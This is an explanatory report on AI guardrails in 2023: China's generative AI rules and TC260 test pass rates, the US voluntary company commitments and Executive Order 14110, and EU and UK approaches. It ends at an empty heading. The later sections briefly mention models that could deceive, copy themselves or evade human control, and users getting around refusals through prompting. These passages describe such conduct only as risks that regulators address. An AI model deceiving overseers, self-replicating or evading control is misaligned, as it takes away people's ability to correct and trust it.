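# National and multilateral guardrails for AI in 2023: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the G7 Hiroshima process

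## AI rules before 2023

In 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, each completed rules or voluntary codes for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union finished negotiating a binding law, the AI Act, in the same year. Rules and commitments that aim to limit harm from AI, whether binding or voluntary, are often called guardrails. Each of these governments had a plan or a draft by January 2023, and China already had rules in force.

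### Models and computing power

Developers don't write an AI model line by line. They run a learning procedure over large amounts of data, which adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the model does its task well. In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic (2026) trace the difficulty of governing AI to this way of building it. An engineer who designs a combustion engine knows what each part should do and can test for it, but a trained model, they argue, can behave in ways far from what its developers intended.

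Many AI models do a single job, such as finding tumours in scans. A general-purpose AI model, to use the EU's legal term, can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or other content. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear.

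A government that wants special rules for frontier models needs some way to pick them out, preferably early. Capability is hard to measure, and nobody can measure it before the model exists. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is easier to establish, because a developer can estimate it in advance. For language models a common approximation is

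C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. That comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The EU later drew its line for the riskiest models at 10^25, about thirty times higher.

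*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), sets out the case for such a compute threshold. The compute behind the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold could cover a handful of models and leave most AI companies alone. But at that rate a thirtyfold gap closes in about two and a half years, and a fixed threshold that once covered a handful of models starts to cover many. Conversely, better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Ritchie and colleagues also record a broader complaint from critics that rules for frontier models might centralise power and spend effort on speculative dangers. Compute is probably best understood as a rough filter that helps a government choose which models to examine first but gives very little indication of what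 an inspection will find.

### Kinds of legal instrument

Governments can put the same sentence about AI into quite different kinds of document, and the kind decides whether anyone has to obey it.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Anyone it covers, companies included | The legislature repeals or amends it; in some countries a court can strike it down |
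| Administrative regulation | A ministry or agency, using powers from a statute | Those whom the statute lets the agency regulate | The agency rewrites it, usually through a set procedure |
| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies; companies only through powers that statutes already grant | A later president revokes it with a signature |
| Technical standard | Expert committees, largely from industry | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to it | The committee revises or withdraws it |
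| Soft law (principles, codes, declarations) | Governments, international bodies or companies | Nobody in law | Its supporters stop following it |

An EU "regulation" is effectively a statute. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopt it together, and it applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its AI proposal gives this direct effect as the reason for choosing a regulation, since some member states were already considering their own AI rules and differing national rules would have split the single market. China's AI rules come from ministries. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes one of them as a "departmental rule". Departmental rules bind companies, though they rank below national statutes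 and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet.

Technical standards matter more than their modest legal status suggests, because a statute can require a system to be accurate or robust, but someone still has to decide which test to run and what score is good enough. Hadfield and Clark observe that governments have left this work to standard-setting organisations in almost all their efforts on AI, because legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones. They object that many of these decisions are value judgements, such as how much risk to a vulnerable group a gain in efficiency can justify, and that industry committees are not accountable to voters for them. They raise this objection in support of their own proposal for licensed private regulators, but it holds even if one rejects that proposal.

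### Where each government stood

The oldest text these governments had in common was the AI Principles, adopted on 22 May 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The signatories were the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the announcement reproduced in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet and respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its results. Systems should work securely and safely throughout their life cycle, and the organisations that build or run them should be accountable for how they work.

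The OECD principles are soft law. According to the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a recommendation expresses a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best. The OECD could have issued a decision instead, which would have bound every member that did not abstain. China is not an OECD member, but in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China had therefore all endorsed much the same vocabulary well before ChatGPT was released. Doing so committed them to little, because the text set no numerical targets or deadlines.

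The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, went much further on 21 April 2021. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The draft would have banned a few uses, including social scoring by public authorities and techniques that manipulate people below the level of awareness. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and have their systems assessed for conformity before sale. They would have assessed most stand-alone systems themselves. For limited-risk systems, the main duty was to tell people that they were talking to a machine or looking at realistic synthetic media. The maximum fine in the draft was €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover,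 whichever was higher.

A system's "intended purpose" determined whether it was high-risk, a test that the European Commission took from product-safety law. Software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk because of what employers would use it for, however simple the program was. The rules were still a draft at the end of 2022. The member governments had agreed their common position on 6 December, but the Parliament had not yet adopted one.

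China already had two sets of binding rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued both with other ministries, and both grew out of the Communist Party's long-standing concern with online content. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) attributes the origins of the first set to concern about Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose the stories and so weakened the party's control over what people read. A 2020 magazine article about delivery algorithms that pushed food couriers into danger later led to clauses protecting workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The rules do not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

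These rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), they give users the right to switch recommendations off and forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. They also order providers to promote "mainstream value orientations". Providers of services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise society must carry out a security assessment and, within ten working days of starting the service, file details of the algorithm and a self-assessment in a government registry. For some breaches, officials can impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000) and suspend a service's updates, which is surely the greater threat to a large platform.

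The second set of rules deals with "deep synthesis", a term that, by Sheehan's account, Chinese technology companies promoted because it sounded less ominous than "deepfakes". The ministries signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. AGORA's English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) requires providers to verify users' real identities, review what users type and what the system produces, and label content that might mislead the public. The rules cover text as well as faces and voices, and their definitions include "question-and-answer dialogues", so the wording also covers chatbots.

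The United States had guidance on AI but no general AI statute. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. The principles call for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative where appropriate. The Blueprint is explicitly non-binding. On 26 January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, released its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had asked for. The voluntary framework groups an organisation's work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will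 accept. The one binding US measure aimed at advanced AI was directed abroad. In October 2022, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, new export controls restricted China's access to the most advanced computing chips.

After leaving the EU, Britain wanted lighter AI rules than the EU was developing. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (July 2022) proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", with no new law at first and no single definition of AI. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would apply six principles in their own fields: safety, security, transparency, fairness, a responsible legal person, and a route to contest outcomes. The government would ask them to try guidance or voluntary measures first.

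The department argued that risk depends mostly on context and that a fixed central list of risks would go out of date. It conceded that this approach would be less uniform. British regulators already had unequal powers. The data protection authority could fine companies, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine those that broke equality law.

The G7 had no AI code of its own. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The presidents of the European Commission and the European Council represent the EU at its meetings, but the EU never holds the chair, which rotates each year among the seven countries and passed to Japan for 2023. The group is not based on a treaty and cannot make law, so its agreements on AI are soft law. France, Germany and Italy also belong to the EU, so a company in Milan would have to obey an EU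 regulation but could ignore a G7 code.

### What ChatGPT unsettled

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing app in history, according to Ritchie and colleagues. The same people used it to draft letters, write code, summarise contracts or ask about their symptoms.

Most existing plans were based on a system's purpose, but a general-purpose model has no settled purpose. If a recruitment firm builds a tool for ranking applicants on another company's language model, the Commission's 2021 draft classes the tool as high-risk and requires its provider to document the training data. The recruitment firm never saw that data, and the company that trained the model never intended it to rank applicants. Hadfield and Clark write that developers cannot anticipate and test every use, and that those who put the model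 to use may be too far from its design to see how it could go wrong.

A second difficulty is that some dangers do not depend on any approved use. If a model can help someone mount a cyberattack, the risk exists as soon as that person has access to it, and no regulator of medicines or banks has obvious authority over that risk.

Officials had anticipated some of the questions that large language models would raise. The British paper of July 2022 included a worked example of a start-up that uses one to sell legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed that the relevant regulators coordinate their guidance to the start-up, but no regulator was responsible for the underlying model. The EU's member governments included general-purpose AI in their common position, six days after ChatGPT appeared. But *Council of EU: General Approach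 on AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2022) left it to a further legal act, after consultation and an impact assessment, to settle how the high-risk requirements applied to such systems. China's deep synthesis rules covered chatbots by definition, though their drafters had mostly had fake videos in mind, and the regulator wrote separate measures for generative AI within months. ChatGPT's release forced ministers to address publicly a question that drafters had put off.

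### Four questions about convergence

Different rules can converge, or become more alike, at several depths. They may use the same words, ask for the same practices, set the same measurable thresholds and tests, or attach the same consequences to failure.

In January 2023 governments largely agreed on principles, thanks to the OECD, and safety, transparency and accountability appeared in nearly every framework. Their practices overlapped somewhat. Both the EU draft and China's rules called for labels on synthetic media, for example, although Chinese providers also had to screen content for its politics. No government had yet set a compute threshold or a common test that a general-purpose model had to pass before release. The consequences for companies differed. Disregarding the American or British principles broke no law, and disregarding the EU draft carried no penalty until it became law,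 but a company that disregarded the Chinese rules could have its service suspended.

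## China's rules for public generative AI, April to October 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft regulation for generative AI on 11 April 2023, three months after China's deep synthesis rules took effect. The two covered almost the same technology, but the older rules suited deepfakes better than chatbots. A label can warn viewers that a video is fake, but it does little about a chatbot's wrong or politically unwelcome text answers. According to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), the older rules also did not cover services that run offline.

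The CAC took comments until 10 May. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, is dated 10 July, was published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, describe the Measures as the world's first legally binding instrument aimed specifically at generative AI. Like their two predecessors, the Measures are ministry rules, which is why they were completed so quickly. A law passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, can take several years.

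### From the draft to the final text

The ministries changed the draft a great deal in those three months. The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with an English version of the final text, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
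|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China only |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
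| Users' identity | Providers must ask for real identity information | No such clause |
| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for the retraining |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services to the public | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise society |
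| Fine set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Issuing agencies | One | Seven |

The change of scope matters most for developers of frontier models. The draft's Chinese wording was ambiguous. DigiChina's translators took it to cover research and development itself, but it could also cover only those who develop or use a product to serve the public. The final article 2 resolves the ambiguity, so a laboratory can train a model of any size, and a bank can give one to its own staff, without falling under the Measures, as long as neither offers the model to the public.

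The draft set a standard of truth for training data that nobody knew how to meet. Developers train large language models on text from millions of websites, much of it false or contradictory, and the models sometimes invent facts. Sheehan called the standard "potentially insurmountable" for chatbots. The final wording requires providers to show effort, which is possible. In July 2023 the Library of Congress reported in *China* that the ministries had also removed the language holding providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources. This slightly overstates the change, because article 7 still requires providers to use data and foundation models "that have lawful sources" and to respect intellectual property.

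Two of the deletions changed less than they seem to. The final rules dropped the identity clause, but the identity checks in the deep synthesis rules still applied to chatbots. They also dropped the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan, but under article 21 officials first apply the penalties in existing statutes. One of these, the Personal Information Protection Law, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations.

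Users also lost a protection that was in the draft, which would have forbidden providers to build profiles of people from what they type into a chatbot. Sun and Zeng point out in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the final text omits this ban.

### Why the ministries softened the draft

Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes Chinese rule-making on AI as a funnel with four layers. At the top, an event creates a problem, in this case ChatGPT. Communist Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities then shape how officials understand the problem and which solutions they will not consider. In the third layer, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies debate solutions. Finally, ministries write the rules and compete for control of them. Ideas move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan finds no sign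 that Xi managed the details of AI rules. State media did not credit him with directing them, and many provisions can be traced to particular academics or think tanks.

The draft rules for generative AI drew unusually active discussion in spring 2023. Sun and Zeng list the technology companies Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes attached to ministries, among those whose feedback appears to have shaped the final version. They infer this from the match between public statements and later changes to the draft, so their evidence cannot show which company obtained which clause. It is fairly clear, though, that the pressure was for looser rules. Zou and Zhang cite the legal scholar Liming Wang, who argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically. In 2017 the government had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030,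 and by 2023 American export controls had cut Chinese companies off from the best chips. A rule that no domestic chatbot could satisfy would have set them back further.

The final text reflects this concern from its first article. The draft was based on three statutes, covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final text adds a fourth, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. New articles also encourage innovation in algorithms and chips and the sharing of computing power and public data.

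The same explanation only partly fits the six additional signatories. Sun and Zeng read them as a sign that the CAC had become less prominent. In Sheehan's account, however, the CAC usually drafts alone and then asks other bodies to co-sign, partly to win their support and partly because they help with enforcement. Four agencies had signed the recommendation algorithm rules and three the deep synthesis rules. The July 2023 rules differed in who signed them. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology had signed neither of the earlier sets, and both have an interest in the industry's growth. The CAC had approved the text internally on 23 May, so if nothing of substance changed afterwards, the debate that reshaped the draft took about six weeks.

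### What the Measures require

Article 4 governs what a model may produce. Providers and users must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of virtues used in Chinese internet rules as the heading for forbidden content. The article prohibits incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". It also requires providers, as a European rule might, to prevent discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health when they select training data and when they run the service.

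Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, meet duties on data quality, and have consent or another legal ground for any personal information in the data.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. Chinese law had previously distinguished producers, who answer directly for what they publish, from platforms, which are liable only if they knew or should have known about an infringement. If a user asks a chatbot for an invented scandal about a local official and the chatbot supplies it, the provider counts as the story's producer from the start. A social network that carried the same story would have a defence until it learned of it. Critics cited by Zou and Zhang consider the combined duties of a producer and a platform too heavy for a young industry. Zou and Zhang defend the combination because the company's training decisions help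 determine the output, but they concede that the definition of a provider is very broad. It covers companies that only offer a model to other programs through an interface. The user who asked for the scandal has few enforceable duties.

Articles 12 and 14 cover content the model has already produced. Article 12 requires providers to label images and video as the deep synthesis rules prescribe, and later regulations set out this duty in much more detail. Under article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. If users are breaking the law, the provider must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, keep the records and report the violations. Zou and Zhang note that the Measures give users who lose access no way to appeal.

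The main hurdle is Article 17, which requires the same security assessment and algorithm filing that the recommendation rules already required of services able to sway public opinion. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and requires the provider to explain the source, amount and type of its training data, how staff labelled it and how the algorithms work. Officials must keep what they learn confidential. Sun and Zeng consider Article 19 narrower than the draft in what it lists but stricter in one respect, because the provider may have to hand over data and technical support, whereas the draft asked for descriptions.

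Under article 20, if a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but resellers offered ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao soon after the chatbot's release. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a guide to filing and assessment by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), reports that a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect. The operator told developers that they lacked the necessary licences and referred them to the deep synthesis rules.

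Where no other law sets a penalty, article 21 allows officials to warn the provider, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the fault. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

Under the older algorithm rules, a provider could start a service and then file within ten working days. Article 17 of the Measures requires an assessment and a filing but gives no deadline. In practice, filing has worked much like a licence. Sun and Zeng cite a report that by 4 September 2023 eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to open their services to the public.

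TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out what a company has to prove, which the Measures do not. It released a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), in October 2023 and the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on 29 February 2024. The main pass rates are the same in both. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, SenseTime and Zhipu AI, which have to meet the requirements themselves, helped draft the final version.

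A company that wants to launch a chatbot can train its own model or build on someone else's foundation model, provided that model has already been through filing. Before collecting data from any source, the company checks a portion of it, and if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use the source. It repeats the check after collection and filters what remains.

The company then prepares its tests around 31 risks, which TC260 sorts into five classes:

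- eight violations of core socialist values, from subversion to pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information.

For these risks, it writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords. It also writes a bank of 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another of 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

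| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of all 31 risks |
| Training data, checked with keywords and software classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, checked separately by people, by keywords and by a classifier | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
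| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Take the check of answers by people. The company draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank, puts them to the chatbot and has reviewers read the replies. If they find 93 replies that contain at least one of the 31 risks, the qualified rate is

(1,000 − 93) ÷ 1,000 = 90.7%

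and the chatbot passes. With 101 bad replies the rate is 89.9% and it fails. The sample is large enough to make luck a minor factor. A chatbot that gave acceptable replies to 88% of such questions in the long run would pass only about three times in a hundred.

A chatbot can still pass overall while failing every question on one risk. TC260 recommends at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two classes, but only 20 for each of the others. In a bank of 2,000, a risk with 20 questions contributes about ten to a random sample of 1,000. The chatbot could get all ten wrong and still be allowed 90 more failures. The company also writes the questions, so the result depends heavily on how hard it has tried to expose its own product's faults.

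A chatbot that refused every question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, which allows it to refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions it ought to answer. To satisfy TC260, developers therefore have to train a model to give acceptable answers about Chinese history, rather than to refuse all questions on the subject.

The company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the assessment report, though one person may sign in two of these capacities. The company can do the testing itself or hire an outside assessor. A failed item does not automatically end the process, since the company can explain the failure and give a plan to correct it, and TC260 offers its document to the authorities as a reference for their own judgement. The company applies through the local office of the CAC, and the national office completes the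 filing. Once the service is running, the provider must show the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

A company that only connects its app to a model already on file can use an easier procedure and register with the local office. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year, which implies 64 at the end of 2023. Another 105 apps had registered by the end of 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals a year later at 748 filed services and 435 registered apps. The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. These totals show that the procedure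 did not stifle the industry. But they count only successes, so they don't show how many applicants failed or gave up, or how many softened their models beforehand.

### Censorship rules or safety capacity

Many Western commentators treated the Chinese rules as censorship with some technical additions, and much in the texts supports that view. Sheehan ranks control of information first among the government's goals, ahead of addressing social harms and achieving industrial leadership. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that parts of the April draft resembled principles often promoted as democratic, but that its vague language gave officials great leverage over companies and that it did not cover the government's own use of AI. The final text did not cover that use either. TC260's recommended keyword minimums also show an order of priorities. It recommends at least 200 keywords for each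 of the eight risks under core socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for risks to copyright, privacy and health.

Sheehan argues that the rules deserve serious attention because of the regulatory tools behind them. The CAC built its algorithm registry for recommendation feeds, then reused it for deep synthesis and generative AI, and the registry could also support rules with quite different aims. Disclosure forms, audits and performance standards can support either censorship or democratic oversight, depending on the country. Officials were also learning as they worked. When CAC staff first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies had to explain it with metaphors. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm, which is tedious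 for them but teaches a regulator how such a product fits together.

In one non-political passage of its final document, TC260 tells providers to watch for long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to attend to the danger that people will use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The October draft had no such clause. The clause has no question bank, sample size or pass rate, and none of the 31 risks deals specifically with help in making weapons.

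On balance, the censorship reading describes the purpose of the 2023 rules correctly, and Sheehan is right about their by-product. By the end of that year China had a working system for reviewing finished chatbots before public release, with staff, forms and legal powers. Adapting it to check for dangerous capabilities would take more than new test questions. A keyword list can catch a banned slogan, but it takes a chemist to judge whether an answer would help someone make a nerve agent. A pass rate that tolerates one bad answer in ten is also far too loose for such a check. And because article 2 covers only services offered to the public, a developer could build a dangerous model and use it internally without any review under these rules.

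The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, keeps the tests' 31 risks and 90% pass rate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

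### The Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023, a week after TC260 released its draft, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The foreign ministry published the text, a page or two of soft-law principles with no signatories, deadlines or numbers.

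Some of the Global AI Governance Initiative's requests are similar to the OECD principles. It asks governments to protect privacy, prevent discrimination, keep AI under human control, and set up testing and assessment according to levels of risk. Other requests concern relations between states. Countries that supply AI abroad are asked to respect the receiving country's sovereignty and laws, and the initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs. Article 20 of the Interim Measures had already applied that view of sovereignty to foreign chatbots.

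The initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" drawn along ideological lines and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. The United States had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China the day before. The initiative calls for developing countries to have an equal voice and for governments to discuss setting up an international AI institution within the United Nations. China has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council but is not a member of the G7 or the OECD.

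In the initiative, China sought room to develop its own industry and a forum in which it had a vote. It did not ask anyone to copy the filing system or the 31 risks, which agrees with Sheehan's judgement in July that being a model for other countries was only a "nice-to-have" for Beijing. Two weeks after the initiative, China signed the declaration of the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park alongside the United States.

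## American company commitments and executive order, July to October 2023

On 21 July 2023, eight days after China published its Interim Measures, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American AI companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed a similar text on 12 September. On 30 October, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required the largest developers to report to the government on some of the matters in the commitments.

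### What the companies promised

The July text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces in full, contains eight commitments. The most detailed is about red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The companies promised to red-team every major new model within the text's scope, using outside experts as well as their own staff, and to give significant attention to:

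- ways the model could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop or use;
- its ability to find and exploit flaws in software;
- the effects of connecting it to tools and other systems, including physical ones;
- its capacity to copy itself;
- bias, discrimination and other risks to society.

The commitments covered weapons, which China's draft tests of October 2023 did not, but unlike those tests they set no pass rates. The companies described model evaluation as an open area of science and promised to develop a testing regime. A company could find a dangerous capability, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise to test.

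The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without its developer's safeguards. The companies would limit access to employees who needed it, store the weights securely and set up a programme to detect insider threats. They would also offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses. A company could still choose to publish its weights. In the think tank CNAS's annotated version of the commitments (2023), Tim Fist suggested that limits were probably needed on how widely developers could distribute models that could threaten national security.

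The companies also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The forum could develop common standards, and it would involve governments, academics and civil society.

The labelling promise covered sound and images but not text, and it exempted the default voices of AI assistants. Companies would develop watermarks (signals embedded in a file) or provenance data (a record of where the file came from), along with tools for checking whether their own system had made a particular item.

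The companies committed to publishing a report on each significant new model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests, leaving out details too dangerous to disclose. The last two commitments, to prioritise research on societal risks and to apply frontier AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, are so broad that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them.

### Which models the promises covered

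In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, highlight the July announcement's explicit focus on frontier models. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises on testing and reporting therefore did not apply to any model publicly available in July 2023.

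The word "current" also left it unclear which later models were covered. If it meant July 2023, every later model stronger than GPT-4 was within scope. If it meant the time of each model's release, only a model stronger than all its rivals would count, and a company whose models were always a close second would never have to test them. The list of examples favours the first reading, but the text is not explicit.

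The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the September signatories as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the eight July commitments but applies them to models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has already produced. A Cohere language model better than its last one but weaker than GPT-4 would be covered by the September text, though not by the July text. The change was probably necessary, since few of the eight companies were competing to build the world's most capable model.

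The September text is looser in other ways. Companies had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they would test and share information in ways consistent with privacy laws and their existing contracts. A new sentence states that companies have different responsibilities depending on their part in developing a system. That is reasonable for a firm that mainly sells chips or prepares training data, but it makes each signatory's promises harder to identify.

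### What could enforce a promise

Both texts were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Neither set deadlines or penalties, or assigned anyone to check compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes the absence of any compliance mechanism.

The law firm Kelley Drye nevertheless saw a way to enforce the commitments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, and state authorities have nearly identical powers. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* cites FTC cases against companies for falsely claiming to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The false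 claims were illegal even though joining the programmes was voluntary. The firm considers the promises to test models and publish their limitations specific enough to enforce.

This argument is strongest where a breach is easy to observe. If a company released a covered model and published no report, the FTC could point to the missing report. It would be much harder for the FTC to prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" research or had not tested rigorously enough, because the commitments set no standard for either. Kelley Drye concedes that the wording leaves companies leeway and that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements. Companies' record of keeping the commitments after 2023 was mixed.

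### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave federal agencies tasks on subjects from hiring and health care to immigration and copyright. *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* (Raul and Mushka, 2024) contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which ranks uses of AI by risk. The order instead told agencies to apply their existing legal powers to most uses, and it reserved its special duties for the most powerful models.

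The order called these "dual-use foundation models", since the same model can serve civilian and military or harmful purposes. To meet the definition, a model had to have all of these features:

- it learns from broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data rather than from labels that people have added;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
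- it works across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such a risk. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The third example is striking because it concerns the behaviour of the model itself as well as what people do with it.

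Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents still qualified if the underlying model contained the information. This makes sense for a security rule, because users sometimes get around a model's refusals through prompting, and a thief who copies the weights can retrain the model to remove them.

Nobody can apply this definition to a model before it exists, so the order set reporting duties for "potential" dual-use foundation models and used training compute to decide which developers had to report.

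### Reports under the Defense Production Act

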